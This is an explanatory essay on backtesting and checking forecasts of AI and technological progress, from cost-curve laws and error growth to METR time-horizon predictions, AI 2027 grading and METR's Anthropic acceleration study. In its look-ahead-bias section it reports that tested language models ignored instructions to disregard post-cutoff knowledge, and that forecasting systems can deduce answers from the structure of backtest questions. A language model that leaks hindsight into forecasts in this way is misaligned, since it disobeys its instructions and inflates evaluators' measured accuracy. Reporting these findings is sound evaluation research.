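A backtest fits a model only to data up to some past date, then scores its forecasts of what happened next. The outcomes are already known, so nobody has to wait for them. Epoch AI's comparison of eight growth curves was a backtest.

### How a rolling backtest works

A rolling backtest repeats the same steps at a series of dates:

1. Choose a cutoff date.
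2. Fit the model using only what a forecaster could have known on that date.
3. Forecast one or more later dates.
4. Score the forecasts against the outcomes.
5. Move the cutoff forward and start again.

Suppose the longest task time horizon was 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6 doublings above its starting level at the end of five successive years. The model projects the average growth over the previous two years forward. All the numbers below are in doublings.

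| Cutoff | Fitted growth per year | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 1.5 | Year 4 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Year 3 | 1.5 | Year 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 1.5 | Year 5 | 5.5 | 6 | +0.5 |

Five measurements gave three forecasts, but two of those forecasts are checked against the same outcome, and all three use overlapping data. In a backtest, the number of forecasts grows much faster than the amount of independent evidence.

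### Rival laws for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested six proposed laws of falling costs on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. The two best-known laws are:

Moore's law: log(cost) = *a* − *bt*

Wright's law: log(cost) = *a* − *b* log(cumulative production)

Under Moore's law, in this general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four were a law based on annual production, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two laws that each combined two causes.

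Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The law that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the final comparison. The other combined law forecast poorly over long horizons, and they attributed this to its extra parameter.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When production grows exponentially, the two formulas give the same forecasts, so even data on 62 technologies could hardly show whether progress came with time or with effort. AI has the same problem, because computing power, research staff and spending have all risen together. Researchers will find it hard to separate a trend model from a structural one by backtesting until the growth rate of one of those inputs changes.

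The backtest of Wright's law also used the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that this information should make Wright's law more accurate, but finds that the two laws' errors are highly correlated. A structural model of AI would get the same advantage if its builders backtested it with the actual later figures for chips and spending.

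### How uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used backtests to learn how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here μ is the average yearly change and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each shock shifts all later values, unlike scatter around a fixed line. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last *m* yearly changes.

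Two things make it wrong. New shocks accumulate, which adds τ*K*² to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and multiplying it by τ years adds τ²*K*²/*m*. Since *K* has to be estimated too, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

With five past changes, this is 2.4 at one year and 60 at ten years, so the typical error grows fivefold. Accumulating shocks alone would make it grow only 3.2-fold.

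Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's own volatility, which put technologies as different as milk and transistors on the same scale and let them pool 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The likely reason is that shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. The formula matched the errors once they added one correlation parameter, with the same value for every technology. They chose that value, 0.63, to fit these errors, so the close match is partly in-sample. The average of the estimates from the individual series was only 0.25, a value inconsistent with the errors.

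Because their 6,391 forecasts overlapped and so were not independent, Farmer and Lafond simulated many copies of the whole dataset under their model, ran the same backtest on each copy, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. People who build models of AI progress or risk could do the same. This method avoids relying on fragile variance estimates, which are a problem with the Diebold-Mariano test.

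Pooling several series helps because one short series contains almost no information about long-range errors. For example, yearly task time horizons from 2019 to 2026 provide only eight values. If each forecast is based on five yearly changes, those values allow three forecasts, none more than two years ahead. Pooling also helps with parameters that a single series cannot estimate well. METR (2026) found something similar in its own data, where logistic curves with one slope for all AI systems predicted held-out groups of tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each system.

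### Does AI belong in the pool?

Pooling assumes that all the technologies follow the same kind of process and differ only in their growth rate and volatility. If AI also follows that kind of process, we can use the other technologies to estimate how uncertain an AI forecast should be.

Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. Their volatility measure, *K*, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, in natural logarithms. METR's original trend, growth of 3.3 times a year, is a rate of 1.19, while the fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84. Extending the relationship beyond their data to METR's rate gives a volatility of 1.3 doublings a year. With six past changes and the correlation adjustment, the standard deviation of the forecast error is about 1.4 doublings after one year and 3.5 after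 three, the latter being a factor of 12 in either direction. By comparison, METR's original interval for reaching one-month tasks spans a little over two years, or about four doublings from end to end.

AI may not follow the relationship, and a task time horizon is not a cost. There is also evidence against a constant growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure sped up by 40% that October. The older technologies also had breaks in trend, and the pooled errors include their effects. But a break that large soon after a cutoff would make a short-range forecast badly wrong.

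The pooled errors may be too small for a technology whose progress might stop, because Farmer and Lafond chose the pool with hindsight. They dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the full records showed no significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster decades ago could not have known which technologies to leave out. They report, however, that changing the selection made little difference to their basic results.

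Dozens of AI benchmarks could not replace a pool of 53 technologies, because forecast errors on the benchmarks are far more closely correlated with each other than errors in forecasting the prices of milk and transistors.

### Backtests of AI forecasts

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a backtest on six benchmarks. The researchers sorted AI systems by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first group and predicted the second group's scores, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third's, and so on. They compared four predictors of a system's benchmark score: its release date, the computing power used to train it, its Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons), and a summary of its results on the other benchmarks. The summary gave the lowest error, and release date gave the highest.

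The better predictors, however, rely on a system's Elo rating and its results on other benchmarks, which are available only after someone has built and tested the system. The backtest shows how well one set of scores predicts another, which is easier than predicting next year's scores today.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to frontier capability scores up to the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated scores over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning systems were about to appear. The small error is encouraging, but they tested only one cutoff.

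In tests on simulated data, a method for detecting accelerations usually caught a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But when growth was steady, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If it had been tested only on data that contained an acceleration, it would have seemed much more reliable than it is.

### Predicting task time horizons from benchmark scores

METR can take weeks to measure a new system, so forecasters have tried to predict METR's results from the system's benchmark scores. These are forecasts rather than backtests, but they test a relationship fitted to past data.

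In December 2025, according to Aigazine, Epoch AI predicted three task time horizons from ECI scores, using a relationship with an R² of 0.92 (it accounted for 92% of the variation). In February 2026 another forecaster tried the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, adding four newer benchmarks to the ECI's method and fitting the relationship to eight systems from 2025. The calculation gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected, mainly because of one high score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that companies were publishing only their most flattering scores, and settled on lower numbers.

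The table compares the forecasts with METR's figures after its March 2026 correction:

| System | Predicted (hours) | METR (hours) | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The December forecasts ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of three, but it came last in METR's measurements. The February forecasts for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were almost equal, but METR's measurement for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.3-Codex.

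The root mean squared error of the five forecasts is 0.64 doublings. The outcomes varied around their average by only 0.56 doublings, so predicting that average for every system would have been more accurate, although nobody knew the average in advance. The high R² was misleading because a relationship fitted to weak and strong systems together can have a high R² even if it cannot rank systems of similar ability. Part of the error comes from the measurements. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is a standard error of half a doubling.

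The later *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's own version of the index and had an even better fit, with an R² above 0.99. It predicted an 80% task time horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, but on an earlier version of the system than the one Anthropic had scored. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. The comparison therefore can't show whether the relationship failed.

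### The modeller already knows the outcome

A backtest has look-ahead bias if information from after the cutoff affects the forecast. This can happen even when later data is kept out of the fit, because the modeller already knows what happened in the later period. For example, Epoch AI's best-performing curves put reasoning systems on a separate, steeper line, an option that a modeller in 2023 would not have thought to include. Any backtest of these curves with a cutoff before late 2024 therefore tests candidates chosen with hindsight.

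The problem is worse when the forecaster is a language model, because it may have read about the outcome during training. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether telling a language model to ignore later knowledge solves this. They gave it economic statistics for a past date and told it to use no other information from after an earlier cutoff. They then repeated the request with the same statistics and cutoff, but said the current date was far in the future. A language model that followed the instruction would produce the same spread of forecasts both times, but none of those they tested did.

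Eliseev and Seleznev also describe a bias that would remain even if the system followed its instructions. The system has a lot of background information about the years in its training data but very little about the months after its release, so its real forecasts may be less accurate than its backtested ones.

The questions in a backtest can reveal their own answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can deduce that she did not, because the question already has an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Likewise, if a 2026 backtest includes the question "Will AI prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2040?", the answer has to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions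 in one published dataset were trivial for this reason.

Searching the web for old pages can leak information about later events too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently because the search engine ranked old pages using what people cared about later.

The safest way to avoid leakage is to use only questions about events after the system's release, which can change the results a lot. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific work, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.7 percentage points lower on awards made after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. Several other systems scored more than 10 points higher on the later awards. Leakage cannot explain those gains, so the later questions must have differed in other ways.

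*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) starts its test period on 1 March 2026, after the knowledge cutoff or release date of every system it tests. That is only 13 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's reported cutoff. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months, because a reported cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model has seen no later data.

### The data have changed since

A backtest also needs the data vintage that existed at the cutoff. Suppose that a modeller wants to know how well an exponential trend would have predicted Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from GPT-5, released six months earlier. METR has published two estimates of GPT-5's task time horizon and several doubling times. Here are three versions of the same backtest, scored against METR's corrected figure of 12 hours:

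| GPT-5's time horizon | Doubling time | Forecast | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 minutes (August 2025) | 212 days (March 2025) | 4.2 hours | +1.5 |
| 214 minutes (January 2026) | 212 days (March 2025) | 6.5 hours | +0.9 |
| 214 minutes (January 2026) | 131 days (January 2026) | 9.3 hours | +0.4 |

Only the first row uses numbers that a forecaster had in August 2025. The last row looks much better, but METR estimated that row's doubling time partly from systems released after August. The comparison in the first row is slightly unfair, because the forecast refers to METR's original task suite and METR measured Opus 4.6 only on the new one. The change of suite accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.5 doublings.

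Recorded outcomes can also be revised. METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, on 20 February 2026, was 14.5 hours (870 minutes), as *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded that day. Eleven days later, METR lowered it to about 12 hours because a regularization mistake had made every system's success curve too shallow, which inflated the estimates for the strongest systems.

The correction changed which of the February forecasts looked worse. The forecast for Opus 4.6 missed the original figure by 0.7 doublings, and the one for GPT-5.3-Codex missed by 0.3. Both missed the corrected figures by about 0.5, the Codex forecast by slightly more.

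Indices built from many benchmarks have a less visible version of this problem, because new results can change the scores of old systems. Soon after the February forecasts, Google published a long list of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those scores changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in the recalculated forecasts. When Anthropic recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, the predicted task time horizon of Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 hours to 15.4. A backtest that uses today's index for a 2024 cutoff therefore contains later information, even if it leaves out every later system.

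METR keeps its original series online next to the current one and dates each change, so a modeller can reconstruct much of what was known at a given time. Any group that publishes an index could do the same by saving a dated copy with every update.

### Keeping the best of many models

Modellers often try many versions of a model and report the one with the best backtest. Suppose someone tries 20 versions, none of them truly better than a simple trend, and tests each against the trend at the 5% level. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will look significantly better. Versions of the same model usually have correlated errors, which lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5%.

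In 2000 the econometrician Halbert White published a correction called the reality check. For each version, the modeller calculates how far its average loss falls below that of the benchmark model, here the simple trend. The modeller then takes the largest of these differences and multiplies it by √*n*. To estimate how large this maximum would be by luck, the modeller builds artificial samples by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, using the same dates for every version. In each sample, the modeller recalculates every version's difference, subtracts its original difference so that no version has a true advantage, and records the largest result, again multiplied by √*n*. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima at least as large as the real one.

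The reality check loses power when the list includes bad versions. A bad and erratic version can produce large artificial maxima, which make it harder for a good version to stand out. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability divides each average by its standard error, so that erratic versions count for less. It also leaves the poor averages of clearly bad versions in place in the artificial samples, so that these versions don't affect the result. With ten outcomes, a version counts as clearly bad if its average is more than 1.29 standard errors below zero.

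Both tests need a benchmark model, but the model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, does not. The procedure tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest, until the test no longer rejects equal accuracy. The models left should include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if there are enough data.

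With ten outcomes, the set will usually contain nearly every model. Suppose the loss differentials vary as much as they did in the eight invented quarters, with a standard deviation of 0.47, and model B again has an average loss of 0.275. With two models and independent outcomes, the procedure is close to an ordinary t-test and removes the other model only if its average loss is at least 0.34 higher than B's, which makes it more than double B's. With ten models, a simple correction for nine comparisons raises the required gap to about 0.54, so a model with nearly three times B's loss could stay in the set. In the ten-model case, a model whose true disadvantage was 0.4 would be removed only about a quarter of the time.

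These figures are approximate, because the real procedure uses resampling instead of a t-test. Resampling is unreliable with so little data. Ten outcomes contain only seven different blocks of four consecutive quarters, so the artificial samples are all much alike. If the set retains nine models out of ten, we cannot tell from the data which of the nine is best, and some of them may be very poor.

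*The Validation Crisis* (Saks 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading systems, argues that AI forecasters ignore this problem. One of its examples is Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could automate all cognitive work, which has about 70 adjustable parameters. Even changing them two at a time gives more than 2,400 pairs to explore. Saks adapted a correction from finance that widens a forecast's interval according to how many versions its maker tried, and predicted in advance that it would widen the interval of one well-known AI forecast at least 2.3-fold. The correction widened the interval only 1.285-fold, and Saks reported the failure prominently.

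The result doesn't show that the original interval was nearly right. The finance formula assumes independent data from a stable process, and data on AI progress don't meet those assumptions. It also requires the number of versions tried, which AI forecasters rarely disclose. White's and Hansen's tests require the losses of every discarded version. A modeller who logs each version when first running it can supply these losses, but an outsider who sees only the published model cannot reconstruct them.

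## Can a long-range model be tested on its early predictions?

Nobody can tune a published forecast to outcomes that are still unknown, so it avoids the hindsight that weakens a backtest. But a long-range model's main prediction may not be testable for decades. Most such models also predict outcomes in the next few years, such as benchmark scores or the cost of training an AI system, and both supporters and critics treat these early results as evidence about the main prediction.

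### Early results count only where rivals disagree

An early outcome tests a model only to the extent that the model and its rivals gave that outcome different probabilities. Suppose a fast model predicts fully automated AI research by 2028 and a slow one predicts it by 2045. If both give a 90% chance to a new coding record this year, the Bayes factor is 1 and the record doesn't favor either model. If the fast model gives some other event an 80% chance and the slow one gives it 40%, the odds of the fast model being right rather than the slow one double if the event happens and fall to a third if it doesn't. A long list of correct predictions can therefore be weak evidence for a model if its rivals would have made the same ones.

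For quantities, suppose that each model's forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and that the two central forecasts are *g* apart. If one model is right, the logarithm of the Bayes factor in its favour is on average

*g*²/(2*s*²)

The four-month exponential and the accelerating curve compared earlier differ by 0.39 doublings after one year. If *s* is one doubling, the typical Bayes factor is 1.08. After two years the two curves differ by 2.7 doublings and the typical factor is 38, so nearly all the evidence comes from the second year.

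Even a clear failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Suppose a model predicts that the computing power used in training will grow eightfold, because spending will quadruple and each dollar will buy twice as much. If computing power grows only fourfold, either assumption could be wrong. Errors can also cancel. If spending doubles and each dollar buys four times as much, the eightfold forecast is exactly right, although both assumptions were wrong by a factor of two. The forecast will then fail as soon as one input changes pace. Checking each input separately catches these errors, but only for inputs that someone can observe.

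### Biological anchors, input by input

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released a draft of the biological anchors model, which estimates when someone will be able to afford to train a human-level AI. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take, using biological comparisons ("anchors") such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up.
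2. Forecast how much computation a developer could afford each year, by multiplying spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how far better methods reduce the computation needed.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The answer was about 2050, which Cotra later moved to about 2040, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Neither date has arrived, but the inputs to the second step can already be checked. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, did this in a retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

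| Input | Cotra's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years | Close to the forecast |
| Computation per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | Close to the forecast |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Up about 30% a year | Up about 200% a year |
| Length of training runs | Left out | A smaller error, which also made the forecast too slow |

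The spending forecast is the most impressive success. In 2020 few people expected companies to spend a billion dollars training a single system, so a rival model would likely have assigned this a low probability.

The error on algorithms was large enough to make the model's main forecast date badly wrong. Over five years, the forecast growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243, so the forecast for this input was too low by a factor of 65. Suppose that human-level AI needed a million times more effective computation (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) than developers could afford in 2025. With all three of Cotra's growth rates, developers could afford that much in about 16 years, but correcting only the algorithmic rate cuts the time to eight years.

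Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much less computation it took over time to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They found that the amount halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a lower rate and said this was the input she was least sure of. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones, and AlexNet's task was an easy one. This variation also makes the "actual" figure of 200% much less certain than a figure for spending.

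An early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, had warned that this complicated model might depend on just one or two guesses, and he thought the crucial one was the price of hardware. He was right that the model depended on so few guesses but wrong about which one was crucial, which shows how hard it is to find a model's weak point before any outcomes arrive.

Tom Davidson later extended Cotra's model to include AI's own contribution to AI research. He and Cotra made similar forecasts for spending and hardware, and both greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. The two models' agreement was weaker support than it may have seemed, because they shared their biggest error.

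None of these checks tests the first step, estimating how much computation human-level AI requires, because growth in spending or efficiency doesn't show how much is needed. The forecast date depends just as much on this estimate, so a model with perfect inputs for the second step could still be wrong by decades.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. Its authors included many checkable predictions and have graded them several times.

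The AI 2027 story is faster than the team's median forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by one of the team, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already slipped to 2028. Others on the team had later medians. The essay suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean about an 80% chance that reality would be slower. The team therefore expected reality to fall somewhat behind the scenario, and this counts against them only if the lag is large.

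They grade the scenario with a pace-of-progress multiplier. A value of 1 means progress is as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. If eight months of progress in the scenario takes 12 months in reality, the multiplier is 0.67. Reporting the lag in months can make the same result look better. In autumn 2025, the post *Checking in on AI-2027* found that predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and called this a delay of weeks. But the scenario was less than six months old, so a one-month delay meant progress was at only about 83% of the predicted pace.

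In early 2026 the authors put the overall pace for their 2025 predictions at about 65%. They averaged within each category of prediction, such as computing power or benchmark scores, and then combined the categories. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so that mean gave the category nearly half the weight.

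An invented example shows how this works. If the seven computing predictions are at 95% of the predicted pace and the other eight average 57.5%, the mean of all 15 is 75%. If computing is one of four categories and the other three are each at 57.5%, the mean of the categories is 67%. The authors preferred categories because they were most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power would achieve, not about how much there would be. That is a good reason, but the choice matters for the forecast. The next table stretches the scenario's timetable by each multiplier:

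| Multiplier | Full automation of coding (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the 65% version to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

An average also doesn't show which predictions matter. The estimated speed-up of AI software research from AI itself, which drives everything that happens later in the scenario, was at only 17% of the prediction. Company revenue was at about 80%, and later exceeded the prediction. The 17% figure was low partly because the forecasters had reduced their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

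The qualitative predictions varied just as much in value. The authors admitted that one of them, about how companies train AI systems to follow written principles, was already true when they published it, so any rival model would have given it a probability near 100%. They missed on a more informative prediction. The scenario puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of the competition, but they judged the real lead among American companies to be two months at most.

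In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the weighting. The two estimates were calculated differently. For the later one, the authors dropped some of the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power, and split the research speed-up into separate public and internal estimates. They would have needed to apply the same method on both dates to show that the pace had changed.

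### A forecast that didn't fit the past

The authors had also published a timelines model to support the scenario's dates. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised it for having very little empirical validation. When titotal extended the model's superexponential curves back in time, they fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. The particular formula for superexponential growth also seemed arbitrary, and a chart the authors had shared widely did not show what the model typically predicted.

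Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that the chart was unrepresentative and their choice of formula fairly arbitrary. They defended including factors for which no data existed, arguing that leaving out something important is also an assumption. They also argued that their model was still the least bad one available. When another critic suggested that they had tuned the parameters to match their intuitions, Lifland replied that he had tried not to but had probably done so to some extent.

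The chart caused problems again in August 2025. Its superexponential line reached a task time horizon (at 80% success) of about four hours by the end of that year, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 25 minutes. Lifland apologised for the chart and pointed out that the line was a simplification. He said GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's central path to automated coding in 2027. Fixing an error in how the model handled AI's contribution to research made it fit the past much better but predict GPT-5 slightly worse.

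Checking the model against past data was the easiest test available, and the authors could have done it before publishing anything. The model's failure on this test exposed a coding error that would otherwise have looked like a difference of opinion about the future. A pass would not have shown that the forecast was good, since very different curves fit METR's data equally well.

### METR's study of Anthropic

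The AI Futures Model replaced that timelines model around the end of 2025. Its most serious test so far uses evidence from one company, Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI accounted for about 80% of the change. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and had interviewed about 15 people.

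The public evidence for the doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the ECI, where METR's figure is 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic systems. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with certain systems left out, and that almost every version gave a figure of about two.

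The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for a jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. With only a year of data after the change, it is hard to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, so part of the acceleration could be the company catching up with its rivals.

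The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is less direct. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. According to Anthropic's figures, the share of research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. Staff using the best internal system estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

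Other causes probably mattered too. METR thought they played a large role in late 2025, according to the extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, so AI's share is still uncertain.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed, from a report of about 100 pages, most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, said the index was just the part of METR's case that Anthropic had left visible, not METR's main reason for its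 conclusion. Ord's objection may therefore weaken the public case for that conclusion without affecting the evidence that was removed.

For everyone else, the study is closer to expert judgement than to a published measurement. The experts had unusually good access, but METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that most of the staff on the project estimated a doubling and that the team disagreed considerably. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in its filing to go public that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year. That supports METR's figure but is not an independent measurement, because both rest on Anthropic's data.

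### An outcome with a probability under 4%

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's study that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure, 1.72. They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which is about 126% of the scenario's pace over the 19 months since it was published. The pace for a closely related quantity had been 17% at the start of the year.

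They also checked the AI Futures Model's forecasts from less than three months earlier. Each forecaster runs the model with his own parameters. Even in the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%.

How much this should count against the model depends on the rival it is compared with and on how reliable METR's estimate is. Suppose a rival had given the same outcome 50%. If the speed-up really was at least 1.7, the Bayes factor in the rival's favour is at least 12.5. But we have only METR's estimate of the speed-up, which could be wrong. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a study like this one would report a figure of about 1.7 in 80% of cases where the truth is at least that high, and in 15% of cases where it is lower. The probability of such a report is then 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15, or about 18%,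 under the AI Futures Model and 47.5% under the rival, so the Bayes factor falls to 2.7. Any realistic allowance for error will considerably weaken the evidence against the model.

It is still a bad result, because it concerned the quantity that the model was built to forecast. A surprise picked out afterwards from a long list would mean little, since among 25 independent predictions, about one outcome with a probability as low as 4% should occur by chance. The result also surprised people who don't rely on the model. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

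The surprise doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because experiments still need computing power. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that work done four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding, which is only part of the work, twice as fast. His assumed growth rate would have raised that to about 2.5 times by November.

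So AI may have been helping researchers far more than Kokotajlo thought, or each gain in their speed may have mattered more than Greenblatt thought. Alternatively, AI may have caused less than 80% of the acceleration, or the acceleration may have been smaller than METR estimated. Each explanation leads to a different forecast. Lifland and colleagues examined several changes to the model's parameters and structure but could not reach a strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

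### Keeping only the paths that match

Modelers can change a model's parameters by hand after a surprising result. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of task time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because of new METR data. He also lowered the 80% task time horizon that he thought full coding automation would require, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. These changes may have been wise, but he made them after seeing the results, so the revised model's fit to those results doesn't count as a successful prediction.

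In November, Lifland and colleagues used a more disciplined method. They left the AI Futures Model and its parameter ranges unchanged and selected the simulated paths in which AI's contribution matched the new estimate. They focused on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human research team without AI. The median arrival date among the selected paths was February 2027. Before the study, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2029 at 50%.

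Filtering has the advantage of updating all the parameters together and keeping them consistent with one another, which leaves less room for the forecaster's mood. It also shows how each piece of data changes the forecast. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the paths that match only the November figure.

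However, keeping only paths close to 1.7 treats that estimate as exact. The table below shows 1,000 invented paths. Its last column weights each path by how likely it would be to produce an estimate of 1.7, assuming a standard error of about 25%, roughly what METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies.

| True speed-up | Paths | Share after a strict filter | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 700 | 0% | 45% |
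| 1.3 times | 260 | 0% | 43% |
| 1.7 times | 40 | 100% | 12% |

The forecast depends entirely on 4% of the original paths with the strict filter, while with weighting most of it still comes from slower paths. A forecaster who trusts METR's private evidence would use a smaller error and move further towards the fast paths, but should say so.

The second danger is that the model's structure was wrong, not just its parameters. Filtering then selects extreme parameter values that compensate for the fault. Suppose the real cause was a burst of new training data, which the model leaves out. The surviving paths would be those in which AI speeds up research enormously, and they would predict explosive progress in 2027 for a reason unrelated to what happened. The low share of matching paths is a sign of this danger, because it means the builders thought such parameter values very unlikely.

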